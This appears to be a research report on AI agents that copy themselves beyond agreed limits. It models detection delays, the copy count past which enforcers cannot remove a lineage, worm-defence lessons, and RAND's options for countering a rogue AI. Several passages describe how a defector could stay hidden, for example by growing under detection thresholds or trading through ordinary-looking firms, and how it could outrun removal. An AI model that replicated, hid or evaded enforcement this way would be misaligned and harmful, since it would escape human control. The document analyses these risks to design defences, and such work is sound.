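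The new parasites came almost entirely from replicators that had lost part of their code, and only rarely from older parasites. They inherited the features the test checked for, so they could pass as healthy replicators. If a copy of an AI agent lost only the line setting its cap, it would have the same advantage.

The defences also weakened when parasites became rare, because replicators with fewer checks could copy more efficiently and took over. Parasites then returned. A restrained majority that saw no defectors for years might likewise reduce its monitoring. The comparison is limited because the simulated parasites needed a replicator to copy them, while an AI defector can start its own copies.

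### From organisms to AI agents

Unlike these organisms, AI agents can plan ahead. Natural selection can favour a defence only after defectors have done some harm, whereas agents and their owners can agree on rules before the first defector appears. Agents can also calculate the likely punishment, so a credible threat could deter one that has never been punished. But defectors can plan too. An AI system might study the defences against it and wait for a good moment to expand, which a tumour can't do. Threats would also do little to deter an agent that expands regardless of the consequences.

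Exact copying helps both the self-limiting majority and the defectors. Because software copies so faithfully, copying errors should produce defectors far less often than they produce cancer cells. Once the majority recognizes one of a defector's copies, it may also be able to recognize the rest. But if the majority's agents are identical, they share the same blind spots and, like the devils, might all fail for the same reason. Using a few different kinds of monitor would make that less likely.

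Communication could make the defence much faster. Fruit flies needed decades to evolve a response to the P element, because each population had to acquire the necessary genes and spread them through reproduction. An AI agent that identifies a defector could send a description to every other agent within seconds. To stop the defector's spread, the others would still have to remove copies faster than it makes them.

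The virus experiments are less encouraging for AI agents. Kerr's prudent viruses survived because migration was local, but a program that can rent servers on any continent is closer to the treatment with unrestricted migration. A rapacious virus also destroys the bacteria it lives on, while a defector paying for its servers leaves them working. Its growth therefore brings no local penalty that would cause selection to favour its restrained competitors. A defector that hijacks computers might face such a penalty if it makes them unusable or prompts their owners to wipe them.

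Network owners could create patches by dividing their systems into parts with separate accounts and limited connections. This might confine a defector to one part, much as a tumour usually stays in the body where it arose. It would favour restraint only if an overrun part lost its resources and restrained agents then replaced the defectors.

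## Finding and removing a defector in time

No one can stop a defector before somebody notices it. The detection lag is the time between its first copying and the moment the majority notices. If its copies double every T, the lineage has by then grown by a factor of

2^(lag/T).

With a lag of three months, a lineage that doubles monthly has grown eightfold, and one that doubles weekly has grown about 8,000-fold.

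People may also notice the damage well before they know who caused it. The research organization RAND built such a delay into a crisis exercise. Players first advised the US President on a cyberattack, and about one game week later they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading around the world. The designers chose that interval, so it doesn't show how long attribution would take in a real attack. But RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which summarizes the exercise, lists attribution as a key need for shaping an international response.

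### The cost of staying unnoticed

Fast growth attracts attention. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how much attention "gray goo" would attract. Gray goo is a hypothetical swarm of microscopic machines that feed on living matter and turn it into copies of themselves. Nobody has built such machines. In theory, the simplest one Freitas considered could copy itself in about 100 seconds, and its descendants could consume the whole biosphere in two or three hours.

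Waste heat makes this pace very hard to keep up or to hide. Building a kilogram of the machines would release about 100 million joules, enough at full speed to burn or boil their food supply. If the machines avoided this by keeping the Earth's average temperature below a fixed ceiling, they could add only a fixed mass each day, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. With a ceiling of 27°C, they would reach this limit when they made up 0.001% of the biosphere's mass, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months instead of about 20 minutes.

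Freitas thought climate monitoring would immediately detect a warming of roughly 4°C. He estimated that the process would take about 20 months if it stayed at that level. But his table gives nearly that long for the final doubling alone, so the whole slow phase would probably take about twice as long.

An AI lineage leaves signs such as server rentals, electricity use and network traffic. If a defector with 100 copies could add only 100 more each month without attracting attention, it would have 1,300 copies after a year, compared with 409,600 if it had doubled every month. It would need about 83 years to match the 99,900 copies of the majority in the opening example. The monthly limit would be higher in a fast-growing industry, where a few thousand extra servers would not stand out, but a defector that stays under any fixed limit cannot grow exponentially.

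Freitas's airborne machines are more worrying. They run on sunlight and multiply until they darken the sky. After 1.85 days they would block 1% of sunlight, which instruments of the time could detect, but 3.5 hours later they would block all of it. Dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, if someone could build monitors that distinguished them from ordinary dust. That would be a millionfold improvement in sensitivity, but because the machines multiply exponentially, it would lengthen the warning only fourfold, to about 14 hours.

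With so little warning, defenders would have to prepare in advance. Freitas proposed storing defensive machines at a million sites, 88 kilograms at each, ready to sweep the atmosphere with a fine net. He wanted them to be unable to copy themselves, so they wouldn't become a second problem. One sweep would take about 24 hours, too long to prevent the darkness. But once the attacking machines shaded one another, their growth would no longer be exponential. They would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, so the defenders could catch up. A later book, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, repeats his conclusion that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

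### The escape size

Freitas also compared how fast defenders disable replicators with how fast replicators copy themselves. If a defender needs 10 seconds to disable a machine that copies itself every 100 seconds, one defender can keep a population of about ten machines from growing. If there are more than ten, they multiply faster than it can disable them. Any enforcement body with a fixed staff has the same problem, whether its staff are people or AI agents.

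A simple model shows where the limit lies. Let D be the number of a defector's copies and r the rate at which each copy starts others. Let m be the removal rate when copies are few, meaning the fraction that enforcers shut down per month. Enforcers can't keep this up when the number of copies outruns their capacity, h. A formula that captures this is

removal rate = m/(1 + D/h).

The rate is half of m when D equals h, and it keeps falling as D rises. Ecologists use the same curve for predators that can eat only so much prey. The lineage shrinks while the removal rate is above r and grows once it is below r. The two are equal at

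D = h(m/r − 1),

which is the *escape size*.

Suppose the defector doubles every month, so that r = 0.69. Let m be 2 per month, which means a copy survives about two weeks on average while enforcers have spare capacity, and let h be 10,000 copies. The escape size is then about 18,900 copies. A single copy that multiplies undisturbed reaches it in about 14 months.

A delay of a few months can determine whether enforcers are able to remove a defector, as these hypothetical figures show. If enforcement begins after 12 months, the defector has 4,096 copies. The removal rate is about twice the growth rate, and enforcers reduce the lineage to its last copy in roughly seven months. If enforcement begins after 15 months, the defector has 32,768 copies. The same enforcers' removal rate is then only about 0.5 per copy per month, which is too low to stop the defector from growing.

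| Assumption | Escape size | Time to reach it from one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18,900 copies | 14 months |
| Ten times the capacity | 188,500 copies | 17.5 months |
| Removal rate twice as high | 47,700 copies | 15.5 months |
| Doubling twice a month | 4,400 copies | 6 months |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 90,000 copies | 57 months |
| Doubling every week | none | grows at any size |

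Giving the majority ten times the capacity would delay the defector by only a little over three months, because it would need three or four more doublings to overwhelm the majority. Slower growth makes a much bigger difference. Enforcers would have almost five years to find the lineage from the earlier example that pays $1,500 to start each copy and doubles every 3.5 months.

With weekly doubling, r is about 3 per month, which is more than m. The lineage then grows on average even when enforcers face only one copy, so they can't count on removing it at any size. By the extinction formula, a lineage founded by one such copy still dies out by chance about two times in three if enforcement is active from the start.

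Detection can easily come too late even when the defector doubles only once a month. Suppose the majority watches only the total number of running agents, which normally fluctuates by 5%. The defector in the opening example has 100 copies in a population of 100,000, so it must add about 5,000 before the increase stands out. This takes nearly six months, which leaves less than two months before the defector reaches the escape size.

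The model assumes that enforcers remove copies one at a time. If they can recognize a file that all the copies share, or close an account that pays for thousands of them, removal may not slow down as the lineage grows, and there may be no escape size. Computer security researchers have compared removing copies individually with blocking them all at once, for programs that spread much faster.

### What computer worms showed

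A computer worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another without human help. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 360,000 machines in 14 hours, doubling every 37 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the Slammer worm of January 2003 at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy becomes 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes.

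The Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). Its growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies competed for network capacity. The worm contained no instructions to do damage, but its traffic disabled cash machines, disrupted an emergency call centre and caused airlines to cancel flights.

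Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards. The traffic was easy to recognize and used a channel that few important services needed. Blocking it relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Well before the outbreak, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw Slammer exploited, but tens of thousands of machines still didn't have it.

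In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used simulations to find out how fast a defence would have to act. They modelled a worm with the share equation, with infected machines in place of the defector's copies. They assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses. As with Code Red, each infected machine tried addresses at random, ten per second. At that rate, simulated infections doubled in about 14 minutes, faster than those of the real Code Red. A defence counted as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours in 95% of runs.

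The test is this strict because chance early in an outbreak affects how far the worm spreads, so a defence designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail. Without any defence, the worm infected 55% of vulnerable machines in four hours on average, but in an unlucky run it could infect 80%.

One defence was blacklisting, in which every other machine ignores traffic from a machine known to carry the worm. It was completely effective if defenders blocked each infected machine within 20 minutes. Only about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine trying ten addresses a second needed about 20 minutes to find its next victim. If defenders blocked machines sooner than that, each one infected fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak died out.

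The same rule applies to AI agents if enforcers have enough capacity to deal with every copy. They must shut down each copy before it starts another. In a lineage that doubles monthly, a copy takes 44 days on average to start another, while Palisade's copies took about 50 minutes per successful step.

The other defence was content filtering, which recognizes the worm's code and blocks it wherever it comes from. This gave defenders two hours instead of 20 minutes, because identifying one copy was enough to stop them all. The advantage disappears if the copies look different, since defenders then have to identify them separately.

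Faster worms leave defenders much less time. If each infected machine tried 100 addresses a second, defenders would have to act within 3 minutes with blacklisting, or 18 minutes with content filtering, to keep infections to 10%. Each copy of Slammer averaged about 4,000 tries a second in the early phase. At that rate, it needed only about 14 seconds to find another of the 75,000 vulnerable machines, so blacklisting would have had to work within that time. Content filtering would have needed to start within about 80 seconds to stop the worm at 1%, and only an automatic defence could have met either deadline.

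A fast defence can still fail if it has gaps. Moore and colleagues repeated the simulation on a map of the real internet, with content filtering starting after two hours. When three quarters of the networks protected their own customers, the Code Red-like worm still reached more than 25% of vulnerable machines within a day. It reached less than 5% when the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered all the traffic they carried. Filtering at a few large providers worked better than filtering at thousands of smaller networks because most traffic crosses the large providers.

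The 100 best-connected providers covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but however quickly they reacted, they couldn't keep infections below 18% against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second. That worm still spreads as fast as an unhindered worm making one attempt per second, because one in a hundred of its attempts gets through. Catching nearly all offenders may not be enough, as with policing among wasps.

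Slowing a worm down can make it easier to remove. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how often any machine can contact machines that are new to it. If everyone adopted this, worms might spread up to ten times more slowly, though still exponentially. In the removal model, a weekly doubler slowed tenfold would have an escape size of about 56,000 copies and would take about three years to reach it. Cloud providers could similarly limit how quickly any customer can add servers, though this would also delay honest customers who suddenly needed more capacity.

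Blocking a worm's traffic doesn't remove it from the machines it has already infected. During the Code Red outbreak, the flaw that the worm exploited took 16 days to fix on most machines, and thousands still had it six weeks later. The simulations ended after 24 hours, so they provide little evidence about this longer clean-up.

AI copies would probably be much easier to catch than Slammer. The worm fit in a single message of 404 bytes, while each of Palisade's copies needed about 100 gigabytes, roughly 250 million times as much. An AI copy also needs a powerful computer and keeps it busy. But Slammer could use only one method of attack, and its author had made mistakes in the code that chose its targets. An AI agent could look for other ways in when defenders closed the first.

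### Copies that pay for their servers

The worm results apply most directly to a defector that hijacks computers. A defector that rents computers depends on companies that can switch it off. A cloud provider can stop every machine on an account at once. A payment company can freeze the rent money, but this works more slowly because copies that pay monthly in advance, on different days, keep running for about two weeks on average after the money stops. Network operators can cut a copy off from its customers and from the machines to which it might spread.

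Deciding which accounts to close is harder. A defector that pays its bills may look like any successful business that keeps adding servers. Suppose a provider hosts 100,000 copies, of which 100 belong to a defector, and has a test that flags 99% of the defector's copies and 1% of the others. The test flags 99 of the defector's copies and 999 innocent ones, so about ten out of eleven flagged copies are innocent. If the provider shuts them all down, it harms many honest customers. If its staff check each one, they spend most of their time on false alarms while the defector is still small enough to remove.

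A second, more careful check could help, and it need not use many resources. Freitas calculated that machines could inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, spending 100 seconds on each, using about 10 gigawatts, or 0.1% of the power that humans generated at the time. Inspecting AI agents would be far easier. Running continuously, 23 monitoring agents could spend ten minutes a month on each of 100,000 copies. But they would need access to those copies, and customers with confidential data might refuse. If someone runs copies on their own hardware, there might not even be a provider to ask for access.

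Providers would also have to tell one another what they found. If one closes an account without telling the others, the defector loses only the copies it had there. Suppose providers that host 90% of a defector's copies shut them down on the same day, while the others do nothing. The remaining tenth can replace the losses in a little over three doublings, as long as those other providers have enough servers. If they don't, the defector can't grow beyond their capacity, so partial cooperation might at least limit its size.

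### Last resorts

The options are much worse once a defector has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. He assumes an AI that threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. He omits local measures such as cutting power to data centres, although he thinks they would probably be critical to an overall strategy.

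The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power lines. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then the computers might survive, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and metal walls without windows would reduce its strength tenfold. The explosions could also ruin power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts that this option is workable.

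Shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading and coordinating, but no one can do it in a single step. The United States would have to take control of most of the large networks that direct global traffic, many of which are probably based abroad. Shutting down the central servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier. Twelve organizations run these servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep their own records of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and some traffic doesn't use the system at all.

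Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Any shutdown would also interrupt services such as payments and public safety. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find them without using the internet.

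Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other AI. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power that the rogue AI needs. In terms of Tilman's rule, it would fill the servers that a self-limiting majority leaves idle, but it would have to be a replicator itself. Vermeer would ideally include a way to switch it off, but he treats this as optional because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it. Without a switch, the majority could remove the rogue AI and be left with the vermin as a new defector.

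The other type would hunt down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It could run in data centres that its owners made available, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under human control, but he isn't sure. If the rogue AI rented its servers legally, the advantage would be smaller. He considers AI tools more promising than the other two options, but still highly speculative.

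Vermeer thinks none of the three is likely to be reliable, so he puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on agreeing in advance how to respond to one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a separate RAND report, covers emergency planning. Vermeer's pessimism applies to an AI that is already everywhere and can resist removal. A defector with a few thousand copies in known data centres is a much easier target, and the local measures he sets aside, such as cutting off power or network connections, could be enough to stop it.

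## Whether the majority can match the defector's growth

If enforcers act too late or can't reach the defector's servers, the majority's agents can still lift their own limits. If they copy themselves as fast as the defector does, the defector's growth advantage falls to zero. Under the share equation, its share then stops rising, though the majority doesn't regain the share it has already lost.

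How much it has lost by then depends on the delay. The table follows a defector that starts with a millionth of the total.

| Relative doublings before the majority matches | Defector's share from then on |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 6% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 24 | 94% |

If the defector doubles relative to the majority every month, a majority that responds after a year loses less than half a percent of the total, while one that responds after two years keeps only 6%. Most of the loss comes late, with the majority's share falling by about 45 percentage points between months 16 and 20.

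Detection is only part of the delay, because owners also have to agree to respond and their agents then have to find servers. If the majority grows at half the defector's rate, it still loses ground, but the ratio of the defector's size to the majority's takes twice as long to double as it would if the majority weren't growing.

Savings can make up for part of a delay. In the earlier example, each copy earned a surplus of $300 a month, and starting another cost $1,500. After saving this surplus for a year, an agent would have $3,600 per copy, enough to start 2.4 more, so it could quickly grow to 3.4 times its old numbers. That would offset about 1.8 of the defector's doublings. A second year of saving would offset only another 0.8, and the price of servers would probably rise if every agent spent its savings in the same week.

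Matching the defector's growth takes less cooperation than removing it. If only a tenth of the majority in the opening example lifts its limits, but does so at once, its 9,990 copies grow as fast as the defector's 100, and the defector can never hold more than about 1% of the total. If the same tenth waits for seven doublings, the defector has 12,800 copies and outnumbers that tenth. The other nine tenths' share shrinks in both cases, but in the first it goes mostly to agents that may want similar things to them.

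### Restraint with a condition attached

The majority would do best if it never had to match a defector. Its agents could announce that they will stay small only as long as everyone else does. Suppose there are 150,000 servers, as in an earlier example. A defector that starts with 100 copies can fill 50,100 servers if the others do nothing. If they match its growth from the start, it will have only 150 copies when the servers are full, still a tenth of a percent of the total. An agent that anticipated this response would expect to gain 50 copies by defecting instead of 50,000.

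The threat works even against an agent that cares only about its number of copies, as long as the supply of servers is fixed. It works less well if manufacturers keep adding servers, because both sides can then grow for a long time. It fails against an agent that expects to stay hidden for 20 doublings, or one that doesn't consider consequences.

The majority might not carry out its threat to match the defector's growth. Keeping the defector at a tenth of a percent takes 999 new copies for every one that it adds. If the majority left servers idle so that people could use the electricity, it might reasonably prefer to lose 2% of the total rather than fill every data centre in response. A defector that foresaw this could gain some share by growing to just below the size that would provoke a response, though it would then have accepted a limit on its growth.

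False alarms could end the majority's restraint even if no agent defects. If each of 999 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of mistaking honest growth for defection, and the mistakes are independent, at least one agent makes such a mistake in 63% of years. The others might then see that agent expanding and expand too. Waiting for a second source of evidence could reduce this risk, but it would further delay their response to a real defector.

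### Copying the rival's strategy

Matching the defector's growth assumes that the majority can do whatever the defector does. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money or computing power. If the assumption holds, agents that start with 99.9% of the resources can expect to keep about 99.9%, whatever the owner of the rest wants.

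The name comes from the mathematics of two-player games. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and they can't both win. The proof doesn't show how anyone should play, but a majority facing a real defector has to work out what the defector is doing before it can do the same.

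The forum member Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on the post. He argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes. Users often fail to understand a subtle strategy, and then nobody will tell the AI to copy it. Christiano answered that users needn't choose the strategy. A user could tell an AI to make money and keep the user in control of the profits, instead of telling it to start a car company. Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower instructions, such as scheduling an appointment. He suspected that Christiano relied on narrow instructions when arguing for safety and broad ones when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano said that the narrow methods were steps in training, and that the AI people finally used would draw on the judgment of a smarter one.

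The same choice arises for self-limiting agents. An agent with a narrow instruction, such as "Run at most a hundred copies," can't match a defector's growth until its owner changes the instruction. A broader one, such as "Keep my share of the world's computing power," lets the agent respond within minutes but also lets it expand by mistake. Christiano's answer therefore depends on how well the agent judges when expansion is necessary.

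Dai also worried about people who care less than their rivals about the distant future. Christiano had treated this as a one-time loss, which would lower their starting share but leave the later competition unchanged. Dai pointed out that a one-time loss could still eliminate much of the future's potential value. Christiano agreed that this was a concern and added that some people might hand their resources to an AI with bad values because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

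Dai thought "assumption" was a misleading name, since much of the work would be making it true. Christiano had meant it as a premise for other arguments, but he said he would welcome a better name for the goal of making it true. The restrained majority also has to prepare to match the defector's growth, with spare funds and instructions that allow for an emergency.

### Expanding first and enjoying it later

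A majority that is able to grow as fast as the defector might still fall behind if it spends some of its resources on other goals while the defector only grows. Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, argued in 2012 that this would make almost no difference in the long run. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could also expand at nearly full speed, and start creating those happy lives once their probes had reached the most distant galaxies within range.

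The probes would have to carry instructions for this later stage. But a probe that can cross space and build more probes already needs an advanced AI and an enormous store of technical knowledge. Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might enlarge that store by a billionth and slow the probe by a trillionth. After travelling 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance factors such as meteorite collisions or uneven distances between stars would matter far more.

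A handicap of a trillionth doesn't have time to add up, because the reachable universe is finite. Space is expanding, and galaxies more than a few billion light years away are receding too fast for any probe to catch. In an endless universe, even a handicap this small would eventually decide the outcome, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones.

Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would have to burn some resources for speed, as Hanson's colonists do. Early in the race, burning one star system to make probes faster may win many others, so it is worthwhile even for people who want to live in those systems later. The benefit shrinks as unclaimed galaxies run out, and nobody gains anything by burning the last ones. One commenter agreed but said this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem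 from finding a human with that much patience.

Another commenter asked who would pay to send happiness to distant stars when plain replicators are easier to build. Shulman thought plain replicators would be harder to fund, because the first launches would need a huge effort and few people would get excited about creating something that only spreads. He thought probes with a purpose could provide defence and scientific knowledge, or send back resources from nearby stars.

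The argument is convincing for agents that postpone consumption, but the Eudaimonians never postpone growth. To keep up, a self-limiting majority would have to launch when the defector does. If the defector leaves the same star a thousand years earlier at almost the speed of light, a later probe that is faster by one part in ten million must travel about 10 billion light years to catch up, and until then it finds every site along the way occupied. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried that a race to launch would put anyone who wanted more time to reflect at a disadvantage.

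### Rivals who want only to grow

Carlsmith doubts that strategy-stealing works against every kind of rival, even if AI systems do all the work and reliably pursue the goals people intend, because the goals themselves might be a handicap. Human values needn't become uncompetitive just because human workers do, since parents can hire a security guard who protects their children better than they could.

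Carlsmith distinguishes this from a wasteful race, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Suppose a humane civilization races against an AI that wants only to make paperclips, a stock example in AI safety. Each burns galaxies to get ahead of the other, but both want galaxies for later use, so both would gain from an agreement to slow down. Arms races have the same structure. Carlsmith admits that such agreements are hard to reach, but he is fairly hopeful, because all sides want one and better technology may make commitments more credible.

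Agents with locust-like values have no reason to agree to restraint. If burning a galaxy gets them to the next one 1% faster, they burn it, and by their own standards they lose nothing. An agreement to limit weapons would fail for the same reason if they enjoy building weapons. Carlsmith compares restraint towards them to cooperating with a program that always defects, where the cooperator gives something up without changing what the program does.

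If the two sides expand into separate regions, being 1% faster brings only about 3% more volume. Under Hanson's first-come rule, though, the faster side can win nearly everything beyond the point where it pulls ahead. To keep up, the others would have to burn galaxies too. Shulman's Eudaimonians might then keep their share of the territory but have much less left in it.

Most of the defectors in this report want resources for something other than expansion. If a firm refuses to cap its agents because it wants the profit, for example, the majority could pay it to stop or offer it a treaty. An agent that values expansion for its own sake is harder to deal with.

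Carlsmith lists several other handicaps that good values might bring. Moral constraints are the most familiar. An honest agent won't lie, cheat or steal, so it can't match a defector that hijacks computers unless it finds an honest way to grow equally fast. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, which would defeat the purpose of winning. An agent that doesn't think about such harms may act sooner than one that does. Some values may also be easier to persuade people to adopt.

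Good agents may also have to protect vulnerable dependents, such as biological humans with their frail bodies, which is Carlsmith's example. Suppose this duty takes a tenth of the surplus they could otherwise reinvest, so that they grow by 18% a month while the defector grows by 20%. The ratio of the defector's size to theirs doubles only about every three years, and a defector that starts at one in a million needs more than half a century to become the majority. This is a serious danger only if such fast growth could continue for that long, which is unlikely.

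The majority has to check that its copies still have the same values after an update or a year of experience, and it may slow its growth to do so. A defector that doesn't care what its descendants value can also save money by skipping these checks. The saving is probably small for exact copies of software, but larger for agents that keep learning and redesigning themselves.

Carlsmith concedes that his argument has an unfair advantage, because he can give the rival the worst of all the values an agent might have. A rival with bad values may have moral constraints or dependents of its own, and true locusts may never arise. He still sees a tendency toward them, because agents that begin by wanting power as a means may come to value it for itself, and this could help them compete. So a rival might gain part of the locusts' advantage without being a true locust.

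Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems. If all minds that sophisticated are conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness, and it might be as varied as an ecosystem. But it might also contain a lot of suffering and war. He thinks this is likely enough that he wouldn't want to risk unlimited competition.

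### Whether territory in space can be held

Under defence dominance, where holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it, a majority that has reached its share of the universe can relax. The commenter who guessed that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value based this on an estimate of a roughly 80% chance that space combat favours the defender. The reasoning is that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. Whoever arrives first can use a small fraction of the local resources for defence, while an attacker would have to send far more.

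Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently whether attack or defense is easier, and he is surprised that they feel able to. He doesn't claim to know the physics. If attack is easier, the majority can't defend itself with a small part of its resources, and it faces an arms race that the locusts don't want to end.

The commenter also gave counterarguments. The most efficient structures in space might be enormous and unable to dodge, so a projectile that took few resources to make could destroy a structure that took a great many. Owners would then have to build smaller, less efficient structures. An attacker might also find a way to make stars explode or collapse.

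The worst such possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter put the chance that some agent could trigger it at around 40%, based on what well-informed people had said. The 80% estimate excludes this possibility because vacuum decay wins nobody any resources. If the two guesses were independent, the chance that defenders have the advantage and nobody can trigger vacuum decay would be about 48%. A lineage that wants to grow has no obvious reason to destroy the space it grows in, though other agents might threaten to.

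These are one person's rough guesses about interstellar war, and they are untested. The argument also doesn't apply to present-day servers, which are close together in terms of how quickly software can travel between them. Defense dominance would also protect the defector. It could keep whatever it had claimed before the majority responded, so the delay would matter even more than in the share equation, where the majority might still remove the defector later.

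### Trade and copied technology

On Earth, the majority has an advantage because its members can trade with one another and exclude the defector. In his article for Forethought, Davidson expects larger economies to grow faster, but he points out that countries that trade with one another grow like a single large economy. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, relied only on itself, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. He thinks it plausible that AI could raise the American share above half, and the United States would then outgrow the bloc. For comparison, Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution.

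Ending trade reduces output, because no country makes every part of an advanced chip. In one of Davidson's illustrations, a sudden break cuts output everywhere to a third. A country with more than half of the world's output might accept this, since it would recover in about 19 months if its economy doubled every year. A lineage with a thousandth of world output could not, because it would lose its suppliers and customers, while the others would barely notice the lost trade. But to cut off the defector, the others have to know which companies it owns, and it could stay inside the bloc by trading through ordinary-looking firms.

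Blocs might also split. Davidson imagines a hundred people who each control a hundredth of the economy. If 51 of them exclude the rest and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology could prevent such a split, as could a government able to stop its members from breaking away. If a majority excluded only agents without limits, its members would have little reason to fear being excluded later, as long as they trusted one another to keep to that rule.

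A party that falls behind can also copy the leader's technology, which is usually easier than inventing it. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. Davidson gives the more recent example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. He thinks OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing its o1 model with a graph of performance against computing effort.

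A leading country could try to block this by keeping its technology at home. Davidson expects that to be hard, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, and the new robots would end up in Germany, where they could build more. A government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income and might lose the customers to Chinese companies. He therefore thinks a country could outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort, most likely by a group of allied countries that extends existing export controls on AI chips.

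A lone defector would find it easier to keep secrets, because its copies have the same goals and none gains by selling what the others know. Davidson makes a similar point about companies, which he expects to coordinate better than countries. But because the defector's copies are identical, anyone who captures a running one may obtain the weights and instructions of the entire lineage, and can then study how it makes its money.

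One reply to Davidson is that copying would be too slow. Leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if a leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, a rival who learns each secret a year late is a century of ordinary progress behind. This argument is strong if the rival relies on human spies, but weaker if it has its own advanced AI agents that can take products apart and reproduce them.

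In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) studied such leads with a model of two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI further, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation and slow investment work against the leader. Across thousands of simulations with very different assumptions, leads sometimes faded, but in other cases even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Either rapid AI self-improvement or ordinary reinvestment could produce that dominance.

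The follower gained much more by responding while the gap was small. Responding generally achieved little once AI was accelerating its own development, but it could still delay or prevent dominance that came from reinvestment. This supports an early response, but the simulations don't show that a small defector would win. A lineage with a millionth of the world's resources starts as the follower in every respect, so the same feedback would at first favour the majority, unless the majority's limits had disabled it. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so the model is of little use for estimating how often a defector would appear.

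### What matching costs

The majority can protect its share by matching the defector's growth, but it has to give up its restraint to do so. In the example with 150,000 servers, the agents would have to start about 50,000 more copies at $1,500 each, or $75 million in total. Before the expansion, their surplus after replacing lost copies was about $22.5 million a month. That surplus falls to zero once all the servers are full and competition has pushed running costs up to $3,225 per copy.

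An equally productive defector would eventually drive costs to the same level on its own, so matching its growth only makes this loss happen sooner. Removing the defector early is the only response that would save the surplus. The majority could try to rent the idle servers and leave them switched off, but at anything near $3,000 a month each, that would cost several times its surplus. It could afford to reserve them for emergencies only if each reservation cost less than $450 a month.

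If the majority gives up its limits to match the defector's growth, it spends money and also loses any benefit the limits provided. People may have capped their agents to keep electricity affordable or to be able to supervise them, and a hundred thousand copies may be much easier to supervise than a million. If an emergency clause lifts the cap when a defector appears, an attacker who could fake the signs of a defector could make the majority expand without launching one.

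*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), an earlier RAND study, suggests how much growth a self-limiting majority might give up. It compares economies that use AI only as a tool with economies in which AI agents do research on their own. Where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, the growth advantage reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045. If one economy kept growing that much faster each year, the ratio of its size to the other's would double about every three years. Partial use of agents brought smaller gains, so a majority that only partly lifted its limits might remain far behind.

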